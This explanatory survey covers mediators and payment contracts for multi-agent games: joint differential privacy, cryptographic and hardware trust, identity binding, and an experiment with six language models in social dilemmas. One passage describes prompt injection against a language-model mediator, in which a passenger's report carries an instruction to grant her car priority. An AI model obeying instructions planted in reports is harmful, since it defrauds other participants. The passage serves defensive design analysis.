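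Suppose a strong mediator meets this definition, payoffs lie between 0 and U, and with probability at least 1 − β the advice forms a correlated equilibrium up to an error of η, so that no agent can gain more than η by departing from it. Kearns and colleagues prove that if the others join and follow their advice, no agent can gain more than

η + U(ε + β + δ)

by doing something else.

The proof considers an agent that stays out and plays some action a. If the agent joined but played a instead of its recommended action, it would gain at most η. Staying out differs from this only because it may also change the advice to the others. The privacy condition limits that change, so staying out can raise the agent's expected payoff by at most U(ε + δ) more. If the mediator fails to find an approximate equilibrium, the agent might gain as much as U, but this happens with probability at most β. With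 U = 10, η = 0.1, ε = 0.02 and β = δ = 0.001, the expected gain from staying out is at most 0.32.

The equilibrium is again ex post, though only approximately, so an agent does not need to know the others' types or even have beliefs about them.

### Why the game must be large

Kearns and colleagues call a game λ-large if one agent's action can change any other agent's payoff by at most λ. An agent's action may still greatly affect its own payoff. Typically, λ is about 1/n, where n is the number of agents.

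Their strong mediator simulates the game internally for T rounds. In each round, a learning rule shifts every simulated agent towards the actions that have done well for it so far. The mediator adds random noise to the payoffs before passing them to this rule. It takes its recommendations from the average of the simulated play, which is close to a correlated equilibrium.

An agent's report can affect the others only through its simulated moves, which change their payoffs by at most λ each. The noise therefore only has to hide changes of that size. With k actions per agent, its scale is

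(λ/ε) × √(8nkT log(1/δ)).

If λ is 1/n, the noise needed shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a game with a hundred times as many agents needs a tenth of the noise. In a small game, noise strong enough to hide one agent's report would obscure the payoffs. More rounds bring the simulation closer to equilibrium but also require more noise. When the number of rounds best balances these two effects, the most an agent can gain by deviating falls roughly in proportion to 1/n^(1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many agents.

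The constants in this result are very large. With two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, 100 rounds, ε = 0.1, δ and β of one in a million, and a million agents, the noise has a scale of about 1.5, which is more than the range of payoffs. Some of the noise averages out over the rounds, but the proof requires a scale below about 0.004, which would take more than 100 billion agents. The proof covers the worst case, so the mediator might work well with far fewer agents, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

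Some error is unavoidable. Suppose one agent privately prefers either the beach or the mountains and slightly dislikes company, while a second agent only wants to be wherever the first is. In equilibrium, the first goes to its favorite place and the second follows. But by lying about its preference, the first agent can send the second to the other place and be alone at its favorite. Kearns and colleagues also prove that no jointly private method can bring the error in all large games much below 1/√(n log n). If a method reached that limit, halving the error would take only about four times as many agents, so their own method may leave room for improvement.

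These mediators do not solve social dilemmas, because advice cannot change the behavior of an agent that has a dominant action. Ivanov and colleagues' mediator deters free-riders by contributing much less when even one agent stays out. Joint differential privacy rules out this reaction, because it would let one agent's choice greatly change the advice to the others.

### When agents can lie

Agents can lie to a weak mediator about their type and then use its advice however they like. Kearns and colleagues give an example in which doing both benefits an agent, even though the advice is perfectly private. Agent 1 does not care what happens. Agent 2 is sociable, so it gets 1/2 for going to the beach and another 1 for ending up in the same place as agent 1. An antisocial agent would get the extra 1 for ending up in the other place.

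The mediator tells agent 1 to toss a coin to decide where to go. It sends agent 2 to the beach if agent 2 reports being sociable, and to the place agent 1 is not going if agent 2 reports being antisocial. Following this advice is an equilibrium for either type, and agent 1's advice does not depend on agent 2's report. A sociable agent 2 gets 1/2 for being at the beach and 1 for meeting agent 1. If it reports its type truthfully, it is always at the beach and meets agent 1 half the time, so its expected payoff is 1. If it claims to be antisocial and then does the opposite of what it is told, it always meets agent 1 and is at the beach half the time, so its expected payoff is 5/4.

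The agent benefits from the lie because the advice to an antisocial agent reveals how agent 1's coin landed. In a Nash equilibrium each agent randomizes independently, so the advice to one agent reveals nothing about the others' random choices. Kearns and colleagues prove that a weak mediator works if it computes an approximate Nash equilibrium under joint differential privacy, with the same bound as before.

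They built such a mediator for congestion games, in which the cost of using a facility, such as a road, depends on how many others use it. In the traffic version, an agent's type is its starting point and destination. The mediator simulates drivers who take turns switching to a better route, and shows them only noisy counts of the cars on each road. As the game grows, each switch affects the other drivers less, so no driver has to switch often, and the mediator needs less noise to hide each driver's switches. As of 2015, it was not known whether weak mediators exist in all large games.

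*Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games* (Cummings, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to games in which an agent's payoff depends only on its own action and a few totals, such as the difference between buyers and sellers of each stock in a market. The possible gain from deviating falls faster, in proportion to 1/n^(1/3). The mediator can also choose an equilibrium that nearly maximizes a given linear objective, whereas the earlier mediators could end up in any equilibrium, including a bad one. However, the running time grows exponentially with the number of totals.

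More agents do not always make private algorithms more accurate. *Differentially Private Equilibrium Finding in Polymatrix Games* (2025) considers games made up of many two-player interactions and proves a lower bound of (1 − δ)/(28(1 + e^ε)) on the error of private distributed algorithms, which does not depend on the number of players.

### What stays private, and from whom

Joint differential privacy protects an agent's type from the other agents, even if they all pool their advice. It also hides whether the agent used the mediator, because staying out counts as a report. A jointly private mediator would have given C this protection, whereas in the position auction B learned C's value directly.

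The protection covers only what the advice reveals. A driver who follows a recommended route is still visible on the road, and anyone who sees where the driver parks can learn the destination. The definition also does not limit what is known to the mediator, which receives every report in full, much as the central critic of Ivanov and colleagues does during training.

Protection weakens with repeated use. If a commuter uses a mediator with ε = 0.1 on 100 days, a general theorem that Kearns and colleagues use guarantees only a total ε of about 6.3, with a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails. At that level, a change in the commuter's habits could change the probability of some pattern of advice to other drivers by a factor of about 550. This is an upper bound, and the actual leak may be much smaller.

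### Why anyone should trust the mediator

All these results assume that the mediator follows its announced plan and keeps the reports private. Real mediators may have interests of their own. Ashlagi and colleagues assume that their mediator wants to maximize its profit and that this is closely aligned with serving its clients, but they do not model this link. Even a mediator loyal to its clients may misrepresent them to the larger system. *Mechanism Design with Strategic Mediators*, by Babaioff, Feldman and Tennenholtz, studies mediators who each look after only their own agents, and measures how much worse off this leaves the agents as a whole.

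Agents could do without trust in the operator in three ways:

| Substitute | What it can establish | What it leaves to trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Joint cryptographic computation** | The result follows from the inputs by the agreed rule, and the computation reveals nothing else | The cryptographic assumptions, and often that not too many participants collude |
| **Secure hardware** | A particular program is running on a genuine chip | The chip's manufacturer, and the absence of physical leaks |
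| **Constrained language model** | The agreed model received the agreed instructions and could only give certain answers | The environment, and the model's competence and resistance to manipulation |

None of them checks whether the reports are true or the plan is fair.

### Computing the plan together

In secure multi-party computation, agents with private inputs x₁, …, xₙ exchange encrypted messages to compute F(x₁, …, xₙ) for an agreed function F. No agent learns more about another's input than the result reveals. In 2000, Dodis, Halevi and Rabin showed how two players could use cryptography to replace the adviser in a correlated equilibrium. The players jointly draw a pair of recommendations, and each sees only its own. In 2006, Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern showed how larger groups could replace mediators, even when several agents deviate together.

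*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard technique for two parties. Two companies want to know how many age groups they both target without revealing which ones. Each writes its groups as a row of ones and zeros, and a circuit of simple logical operations compares the rows and counts the matches. The first company encrypts the circuit and its own row. The second obtains the keys for its row through an exchange that hides from the first company which keys it took. The second company then runs the encrypted circuit, and a final key from the first company unlocks the count.

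These protocols take longer to run on larger circuits. Working out the prices in the advertising example takes a few comparisons and multiplications, but running a neural network takes far more. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) put the time for running language models under such protocols at hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of one).

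Cryptography can hide inputs from the operator without limiting what the results reveal. If the advertisers had used it to compute the auction's outcome jointly, no operator would have seen C's value, but the price B paid would still have revealed it. Joint differential privacy limits what the results reveal, but the operator still sees all the inputs. A mediator that needs both protections would have to compute its jointly differentially private advice inside a cryptographic protocol or something equivalent.

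A joint computation by the two agents produces only information, so it can replace a mediator that advises them but not one that moves for them. It could replace the second kind only if the game rejected any move that didn't come from the protocol, for example by requiring a signature that neither agent can produce alone.

### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that the rest of the computer, including its operating system, cannot read or alter. Intel and AMD make processors with this feature, and the large cloud companies rent them out. A mediator could run inside a trusted execution environment on a server that no participant trusts.

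Participants check the program through remote attestation. An agent sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip computes a hash of the program, a short string that changes if anyone alters the code. It signs both the hash and the number with a secret key built into the hardware. The agent compares the hash with that of the published program. The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old answer. Unlike joint computation, this method can handle a large neural network at close to normal speed.

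The agents now have to trust the manufacturer, since whoever holds its signing keys could vouch for any program. Secrets can also leak through side channels, such as a program's timing, power use or electromagnetic radiation. Duddu and He leave such attacks out of scope. Shumailov and colleagues add that the graphics processors of early 2025 did not keep data in memory confidential, and that operators had to isolate them and switch them off between uses. Full attestation also requires publishing all the code, which companies with proprietary models may refuse to do.

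### A language model as the trusted party

Shumailov and colleagues propose using a language model as the third party for tasks that nobody can write down as a circuit. Their simplest example is two people who want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. The two people agree on a model, a prompt to pick the larger of two numbers, 32-bit whole numbers as inputs, and "first" or "second" as the only permitted answers.

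In another example, research groups want to know whether they are working on the same idea. They load descriptions of their projects into a sealed environment, where models compare the descriptions and release only a yes or no. A mediator of this kind could take reports in ordinary language, such as a passenger's explanation of why she is in a hurry.

The proposal requires the model to keep no memory between uses, the environment to control all inputs and outputs, and the participants to be able to verify the model, prompt and restrictions. The model must also be good enough at the task. Shumailov and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that each of these requirements was only partly achievable. They expected such environments to run inside secure hardware at first, which would add the hardware's weaknesses to the model's.

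The researchers tested competence by asking Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether colorings of a thousand random graphs were valid, meaning no two connected points had the same color. The model was right only 35% of the time. It accepted 14% of the valid colorings, and 83% of those it accepted were valid. Newer models are much more capable, so these numbers are out of date. The researchers also noticed that the model wrote correct code for the check more often than it did the check correctly itself. When a mediator's plan has an exact form, a model may be more useful for writing the program than for acting as the mediator.

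Restricting the answers does not prevent leaks if a participant can ask again. In the wealth example, someone who repeats the question with a different number of their own can halve the range of the other's possible wealth each time, and will know the exact figure after at most 32 rounds. A model without memory cannot detect the repetition, so the environment has to limit the number of questions. The same problem affects a cryptographic protocol that participants can run repeatedly.

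Duddu and He report a working prototype from September 2026. They point out that a model running in secure hardware may still repeat private inputs in its answers, so they train it to resist questions designed to extract those inputs word for word. A separate module checks each answer and rephrases any that still reveal private information. Participants can obtain attestations for what the system did with their data.

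In one intended use, three parties each hold a private list of prescribed drugs, and the system names only the drug classes they share. According to Duddu and He, the prototype leaked a negligible amount of information, performed close to the unmodified model on its main tasks and lost less than six percentage points on others. None of its three applications is a game, so the tests do not show how it would respond to agents that benefit from influencing its decisions.

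Such agents could include instructions to the model in their reports. For example, a passenger explaining why she is in a hurry might add a sentence telling the model to give her car priority. An auction formula treats a report only as a number, but a language model may follow the instructions in it. Shumailov and colleagues note that publishing the model makes this easier, because an attacker can then search for effective wordings in private. Keeping the model closed may therefore help protect it from manipulation, but verification requires it to be open.

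### A faithful mediator with a bad plan

A hash shows which program is running but not whether the program is good. The plan that gives A all the gains in the prisoner's dilemma could run without error on secure hardware or as a joint computation. B could spot the bias by reading the plan, because it has only three short entries. If the plan were a neural network, B could confirm that it was the published network and still not know whom it favored.

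Shumailov and colleagues suggest that a public model could check private code during attestation for anything users have said they object to. Users would get some assurance without seeing the code, though the researchers call it only a "soft guarantee". The model can make mistakes, and whoever wrote the code has a reason to write it so that it misleads the model.

Agents may learn more about a trained mediator by testing what it does than by examining how it works. They could run an attested copy on many possible reports and coalitions and compare each participant's payoffs. Attestation would let them confirm that the mediator they tested is the one that later acts for them.

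### Who stands behind an agent

A mediator also has to know who controls each agent, because the theorems' guarantees are per agent and an operator can run as many copies of a program as it likes. Joint differential privacy limits the influence of one report, but an operator that controls m agents can change m reports, which raises the limit from e^ε to e^(mε). With ε = 0.02, a single agent can make a pattern of advice at most 2% more likely, while an operator with 50 agents can make it up to 2.7 times as likely, which weakens the argument for honest reporting.

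*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes shared technical systems for such problems. One is identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company responsible for it. One question in the paper is how identity binding could build on existing tools such as national digital wallets and single sign-on. A mediator could use these links to treat all of a company's agents as one participant.

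Another proposal is certification, which would provide tools for issuing, checking and withdrawing certificates about an agent. A certificate might state which tools the agent can use, how capable it is, how much it may do without human approval, or whether it deletes sensitive information after use. A mediator could use certificates to check what agents report, and being able to check reports is what makes a mediator strong. Certificates work better for lasting facts, such as the size of a delivery van, than for temporary ones, such as whether a passenger is in a hurry.

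Certificates could also cover commitment devices, which bind an agent to a later action. In the reversed two-step game from the previous section, A would lose 1 by staying for the second step. If the mediator does not control A's moves, it could keep A in the game by requiring a deposit of more than 1 that A forfeits by leaving. Without a deposit, someone has to be liable for A's promise, because an operator can shut down a program and restart it under another name.

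*Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a prototype that checks who is operating an agent and whether its code has changed, neither of which an ordinary access key can show. It identifies the operator by biometric data, keeps identity records on a blockchain, and uses the program itself as the agent's identity. Each run produces a cryptographic proof that this program carried it out. The designers report that the system is practical, but they tested only a prototype, not a service in general use.

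Such a proof has the same limits as attestation, since it links a person to a program but doesn't assess what the program does. It also works better for fixed programs than for learning agents. If an agent's network counts as part of the program, every training update gives the program a new identity, so someone has to certify it again or vouch for the change.

Identification reduces the privacy described earlier, because an agent that proves who it is to a mediator lets the operator attach a name to each of its reports. In principle, a certificate could prove one fact, such as that a participant has only one agent in the game, without revealing the participant's name. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* treats privacy-preserving certification as an open problem.

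## Payment contracts and mediators compared

A deposit that an agent forfeits by leaving changes the agent's incentives without taking over its moves. Payment contracts apply the same idea to a whole game. Before playing, the agents agree that certain actions will require one of them to pay another, which economists call a side payment. Each agent then chooses its own moves. Like a mediator, a contract can be voluntary and leave every action of the base game available.

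### A contract for the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose the two agents in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section sign a contract under which an agent that defects pays the other 6. If both defect, the payments cancel. The payoffs become:

| | B defects | B cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| **A defects** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B defects, A gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is therefore strictly dominant, as it would be with any payment above 5. Both agents cooperate and neither pays. Unlike the fine of 6 described earlier, the contract costs the agents nothing if both defect.

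If the contract takes effect only when both agents sign, each gets 2 when both sign and 0 otherwise. An agent who signs alone gains nothing, so it is an equilibrium for nobody to sign, just as it is for nobody to delegate. A contract and a mediator thus leave the agents with the same coordination problem.

A mediator must be able to act for its members, while a payment contract needs someone who can observe what the agents did and transfer payoffs between them. Tewolde and colleagues point out that such transfers are often impossible. For example, someone who gives away an object of sentimental value loses more than the recipient gains.

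### Compensating the agent that loses

Payments between players can achieve outcomes that delegation to a mediator cannot. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, one player chooses between a safe action, which gives it 1 and the other player nothing, and a generous action, which gives it nothing and lets the other player get 10. If the other player commits to paying 5 for the generous action, both end up with 5. No mediator could arrange this, because no outcome of the base game gives the first player more than 1.

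A similar problem in the sacrifice game from the fifth section held the best mediator to a total of 4.5. Suppose the first agent instead agrees to pay 2 to the second whenever the second sacrifices. The first agent then defects, the second sacrifices, and they end up with 3 and 2. The total is the full 5, and each agent does better than the 1 it would get without an agreement.

### Contracts between learning agents

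*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) adds contracts to Markov games. One agent, fixed in advance, proposes a contract at the start of the game. If every agent accepts, the contract changes their rewards for the rest of the game; otherwise, they play the base game.

A contract specifies how much reward passes between the agents for every situation and combination of actions, and it can include a payment on signing. The transfers always sum to zero. An agent that has signed can still take any action, but it cannot avoid the resulting payment.

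Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents can write sufficiently detailed contracts, every subgame perfect equilibrium maximizes social welfare. This is because the proposer can keep the whole gain from an agreement, so it proposes the contract with the largest total payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, A can propose that defectors pay 6 and that B also pays A 2 on signing. A then ends up with 4 and B with 0, which is what B would get by refusing. If B refused whenever it was indifferent, A could offer it slightly more, but A would have no best offer because there is no smallest extra amount. Refusing when indifferent therefore cannot be part of an equilibrium.

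This result is stronger than those for mediators, which show only that a good equilibrium exists alongside bad ones. However, it assumes that agents vote as if their own votes were decisive. Without this assumption, universal refusal is also an equilibrium, because a contract needs everyone's acceptance and one agent's vote changes nothing when all the others refuse.

Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also implies an unfair division. They consider this harmless in a fleet of robots that only needs to coordinate, but not where the agents have separate interests. Letting several agents propose contracts does not solve the problem, because some equilibria may then fail to maximize welfare. They suggest limiting the size of transfers, though this may reduce welfare.

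### Training and results

Ordinary training on the game with contracts was enough in simple games, but in harder ones the proposer may judge contracts before the other agents have learned to respond to them. For example, a payment for cleaning a river looks worthless until an agent has learned to clean in return for it.

The researchers' method, MOCA, therefore divides training into two phases. For the first nine-tenths of training, the algorithm imposes randomly chosen contracts, and the agents learn how to play under each of them. The algorithm then keeps those policies fixed, and the agents learn only which contracts to propose and accept.

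Christoffersen and colleagues tested groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. The first two were a prisoner's dilemma and a public good game with a factor of 1.2. The third was Cleanup, the game with apples and a polluted river. In Harvest, apples grow back faster near other apples, so greedy picking destroys the supply. In Emergency Merge, an ambulance is stuck behind slower cars and loses 100 for every step of delay, while each car loses 1.

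In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the highest possible total reward in groups of every size. In the three longer games, MOCA at least matched a central controller trained to maximize total reward, and often far exceeded it. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where selfish agents did best because there were enough apples for both. In the public good game, MOCA did worse than both the central controller and ordinary training with contracts.

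A central controller could in principle do anything that agents under a contract do. Its lower scores therefore reflect the difficulty of searching a huge set of joint actions and do not show that contracts allow better outcomes. The researchers also designed each game's contracts by hand and left the agents only a single number to choose. In Cleanup, the researchers decided that agents would be paid for removing waste, and the agents learned only the payment per piece, between 0 and 0.2. Ivanov's mediator had to learn which moves to make, though in games where the best moves were obvious.

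### One refusal is enough

Requiring unanimity prevents free-riding. In the public good game with three agents, an agent that refuses the contract voids it for everyone and gets 0, compared with the 4/3 it could get by staying outside a naive mediator's coalition.

However, if a single agent then refuses, everyone loses the benefit. If 25 agents independently signed contracts as often as Ivanov's 25 agents delegated, a contract would take effect in only about 18% of rounds, whereas the constrained mediator usually keeps contributing when a few agents don't delegate. Agents might sign more often than they delegate, though, because they would lose more by refusing.

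The problem is worse early in training. If seven agents each accept half of the proposals, all seven accept only one in 128. During the second phase, MOCA consults only two randomly chosen agents besides the proposer, which raises the chance of acceptance to one in four. A contract can therefore take effect during that phase even if some agents would have refused it.

### Taxes and the right to refuse

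A tax can produce the same payoffs as a contract. If an authority made every defector in the prisoner's dilemma pay 6 to the other player, the table above would still apply. The right to refuse a contract doesn't change the result in this case, because both agents gain from the arrangement.

The difference between a tax and a contract matters when one agent has to give something up. Suppose that in Emergency Merge a car can save the ambulance one step of delay by accepting one step itself, and that the ambulance gains 100 while the car loses 1. A tax of 2 on cars that don't give way would persuade the car to do so and leave it 1 worse off. A contract would have to pay the car at least 1, or the car would refuse. Both raise the total by 99, but only the contract compensates the car.

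Unlike a contract, the tax needs no agreement. One stubborn driver can block a contract among many, or hold out for a larger share of the ambulance's gain. As with mediators, the right to refuse depends on what would happen without an agreement. If the law already requires cars to give way to ambulances, the driver cannot charge for doing so.

### Contracts with a single employer

Ivanov and other co-authors later turned from mediators to payments in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The setting comes from contract theory, the economics of paying people whose actions one cannot fully observe. A principal offers payments that depend on outcomes, and an agent decides what to do. In the basic version, one agent learns a policy for a multi-step task while the principal learns a series of contracts to guide it. The paper presents contracts as a scalable way to align agents' incentives,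 and notes that earlier work on learning contracts mostly covered a single round or made strong assumptions about the agent.

Paying for outcomes costs more than paying for actions. Suppose careful driving costs an agent 2 and raises the chance of an on-time delivery from 50% to 90%. A principal that could observe the driving would need to pay only 2 for it. If it can observe only when the parcel arrives, it must offer a bonus of at least 5 for on-time delivery, so that the 40-point increase in the chance of earning it covers the agent's cost. The agent then receives 4.5 on average. In the theorem by Christoffersen and colleagues, by contrast, the agents observe the game in full. Their contracts can sometimes depend on the next state instead of the actions, if that state reveals who deviated.

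The principal here is an employer with its own goals. It offers payments that benefit both sides, but nothing in this setup represents the interests of agents outside the contract.

### When anyone can promise payments

In the contracts so far, payments apply only if everyone accepts. Jackson and Wilkie's *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (working paper 2000, journal article 2005) examines what happens when each player can commit to payments on its own. All players simultaneously make binding promises about what they will pay the others for each combination of actions, and then they play the game.

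One of their examples is a public good game with two players. Each can contribute one unit at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each player and the second 3. The table gives A's payoff first:

| | No promises | Each promises 2 for the other's contribution | A changes its promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both contribute** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1.8, 2.2 |
| **Only A contributes** | −1, 4 | 1, 2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
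| **Only B contributes** | 4, −1 | 2, 1 | 2.9, 0.1 |
| **Neither contributes** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without promises, neither player contributes. If each promises the other 2 for contributing, mutual contribution becomes an equilibrium. But A can do better by promising B 1.1 for every unit that either player contributes, including A's own, while B still promises 2 for A's contribution (last column).

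If A promises to pay for its own contributions, it does better by keeping its unit whatever B does. B foresees this and contributes alone, because that gives it 0.1 instead of nothing. A ends up with 2.9 instead of 2, while the total falls from 4 to 3. Since B has the same opportunity, the efficient promises are not an equilibrium.

Jackson and Wilkie define a player's solo payoff as the most it could secure if it alone could make promises. With two players, an outcome can be part of an equilibrium without randomized promises only if it gives each player at least its solo payoff. In this game each player's solo payoff is 3, and no outcome's total reaches 6, so no outcome can be part of such an equilibrium. Promises can destroy a good equilibrium that existed without them, but they can also remove a bad one. In a coordination game where the players get 2 each in one equilibrium and 1 each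 in the other, only the better equilibrium survives.

Tewolde and colleagues say this work shows that unilateral promises will not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but whether they do depends on the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, suppose each player promises to pay 5 if it defects against a cooperator. A defector then keeps only 2 of its 7, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If A changes its promise, B can still get at least 2 by defecting whenever A cooperates. Suppose A then cooperates with probability x and B with probability y. The two players' payoffs total 2x + 2y and B gets at least 2x, so A gets at most 2y. This is never more than the 2 that A gets from mutual cooperation, so A has no reason to change its promise.

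The two games differ in the players' total payoff when only one cooperates. In Jackson and Wilkie's game, the total is 3, and a player that gets the other to contribute alone for a small payment can keep more than the 2 it gets when both contribute. In the other game, the total is only 2.

### Promises in small steps

One remedy is to let any player cancel all the promises before play begins. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, show that this works but consider it unrealistic because it assumes players can void one another's binding contracts. They propose instead that players make their promises gradually.

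In each round, every player can promise up to δ more for each outcome, either to pay to other players or to destroy. Everyone sees the new promises and votes on whether to continue. If anyone votes to stop, the players play the game with the promises made so far.

The following game from their paper shows how the limit helps:

| | Second plays A | Second plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **First plays A** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
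| **First plays B** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

The total payoff is highest, at 7, when both play B, but the second player would lose 3. With unlimited promises, the first player has no reason to offer more than 1, which is enough to make B a best response to B for the second player. That offer would leave the second player with −2, less than the 0 it gets when both play A.

When δ is 1, the first player promises to pay 1 more if both play B in each of six rounds, after which mutual B gives the players 4 and 3. If either player departs from this plan, both stop promising and play A. This threat works because a player who does not match the other's A loses 2, and a single promise of 1 cannot offset that loss. A player who departs therefore gets at most 0.

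Geffner and colleagues prove that for a small enough δ, this method can produce any division of the maximum total that gives every player strictly more than some equilibrium of the base game. That equilibrium must be robust to small changes in the payoffs, which they say is true of the vast majority of equilibria. Players who can only destroy payoffs, not transfer them, can still reach any outcome of the base game that is better for everyone. The number of rounds grows as δ shrinks.

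These results show that good equilibria exist, but they don't show that agents will find them. The players still have to choose among many divisions, and Geffner and colleagues suggest a default such as an equal split. They also note that one can regard the procedure as a mediator that collects promises, ends the negotiation and enforces payments. Such a mediator would have less power than one that moves for its members, but more than one that only gives advice.

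### Paying learners to change equilibrium

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) uses the word "mediator" for a third party whose only action is to pay players. The players are no-regret learners, meaning that each one's average regret per round shrinks towards zero. A learner's regret is how much better it would have done by playing the best fixed strategy. The mediator knows the game and a bound on the players' regret, but not how they choose their strategies. It must steer them to a particular equilibrium while its average payment per round also shrinks towards zero.

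A coordination game shows why payment contracts can be cheap. Suppose two learners get 2 each if both play A, 1 each if both play B, and nothing otherwise, and they have settled on B. The mediator offers an extra 2 to any learner who plays A while the other plays B. Playing A is now better whatever the other learner does, so both switch to A. The offer still stands, but the mediator pays nothing because neither learner plays B.

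The paper shows that steering is impossible in general if total payments are capped. The total must be allowed to grow without limit, though more slowly than the number of rounds.

Steering does not solve the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium there. The mediator would have to keep paying each player at least 5 in every round. Steering could, however, help with the coordination problem that remains under voluntary mechanisms. In the mediated prisoner's dilemma, delegating earns the same as defecting when the other agent does not delegate. If a third party offered 0.1 to any agent that delegates alone, delegating would become strictly dominant, and the offer would cost nothing once both agents delegated. The drawback is that the offer relies on money from outside the game.

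### Six language models and four dilemmas

Mechanisms are hard to compare experimentally with reinforcement learning agents, because researchers have to build each agent for a particular mechanism. For example, an agent trained with a mediator has no action for signing a contract. Language models can read the rules of either mechanism, so Tewolde and colleagues could test the same agents under both.

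They used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o, and Qwen3-30B. The prompts told each model to maximize its own points and replaced the names of the actions with neutral labels. The models played four games:

- a prisoner's dilemma
- a public good game with three players and a factor of 1.5
- the trust game between an investor and a partner from the third section
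- the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5.

If both sellers in the traveler's dilemma name the same price, each gets that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price gets that price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2. At every shared price above 2, a seller gains by undercutting the other by one, so both end up naming 2 although they could have had 5 each.

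Besides mediation and contracts, the researchers tested repetition and reputation. Under repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, and they see what happened in the last three rounds. Under reputation, players meet new partners each round and see those partners' records. In one version, they also see the records of the partners' earlier partners.

For both mediation and contracts, the players propose designs and choose one by the approval vote described in the third section, with ties broken at random. A mediator proposal lists one action for each number of delegating players. A contract proposal lists a whole number for each action, which is how many points a player who chooses that action receives from the others or pays to them. Each player then decides whether to delegate to the chosen mediator or, with contracts, whether to sign the chosen contract.

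Tewolde and colleagues ran every possible match-up of the six models three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions. In the scores below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates. The scores for single games follow from the average payoffs in the paper:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public good | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
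|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| **Reputation, longer records** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | – |
| **Reputation, partners' records only** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | – |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

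The last column comes from a simulation of people switching to models that perform better. All six models start with equal shares of the population, and over 1,000 steps those that score above the average gain share while the others lose it. Without a mechanism, this selection eliminates the more cooperative models and lowers everyone's payoff. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it removes models that fail to cooperate when cooperation would benefit them. The researchers did not run this simulation for reputation, because partners change and the models cannot be compared in the same way.

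The models mostly justified their choices by citing their own payoffs and what would be an equilibrium. Reputation did badly even though cooperation can also be an equilibrium with reputation. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record.

### Why contracts scored higher

Before selection, contracts scored 0.106 more than mediation. The paper gives uncertainties of 0.037 for contracts and 0.082 for mediation, so the difference is uncertain. Nearly all of the difference comes from the public good game. Over the other three games, contracts averaged 0.78 and mediation 0.77.

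Tewolde and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. Under mediation, GPT-4o scored 0.243 and Qwen3-30B 0.583, while the other four models averaged 0.84. Once the selection process reduces the influence of the two weaker models, mediation does as well as contracts.

Unreliable models do more damage in larger groups. If all match-ups are equally common, 56% of pairs and 70% of groups of three include at least one of the two weaker models. The public good game is the only one of the four with three players, and its mediator can achieve full cooperation only if all three delegate.

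The format of the decisions may also have contributed to the gap. A player under mediation assigns a probability to each action, including delegation, whereas a player offered a contract answers yes or no. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegation as the dominant choice but still spread its probabilities over several actions to "stay unpredictable", which it could not do when deciding whether to sign a contract. A test that asked for a yes or no on delegation would show how much of the gap comes from the mechanisms themselves.

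Contracts can also require less reasoning from players. In the traveler's dilemma, a contract that makes each player pay the other 4 points for naming a price of 5 makes 5 the best choice whatever the other player does. If both name 5, the payments cancel. No mediator can make delegating dominant in this game, because it must choose one price for a player that delegates alone, and no single price is the best reply to every price the other player might name. A player therefore has to predict whether the other will delegate. Tewolde and colleagues found that choosing an action under an accepted contract involved the simplest reasoning of any decision in the study.

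The average score for contracts does not show the large transfers between the models. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would get if everyone cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.557. In the public good game, Claude averaged 0.846 points, less than the 1 it would get if everyone defected, although its score varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues say that Claude can be "overly nice" under contracts. A mechanism can therefore raise the group's average even if one participant would have done better by refusing to sign.

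### The quality of the proposals

Most proposed designs could support cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, the proposed mediators made full delegation an equilibrium 80% to 89% of the time. The rates were about 22% lower in the traveler's dilemma and the public good game. Some models often proposed mediators that would fail in these games: GPT-4o in both, Qwen3-30B in the traveler's dilemma, and GPT-5.2 in the public good game.

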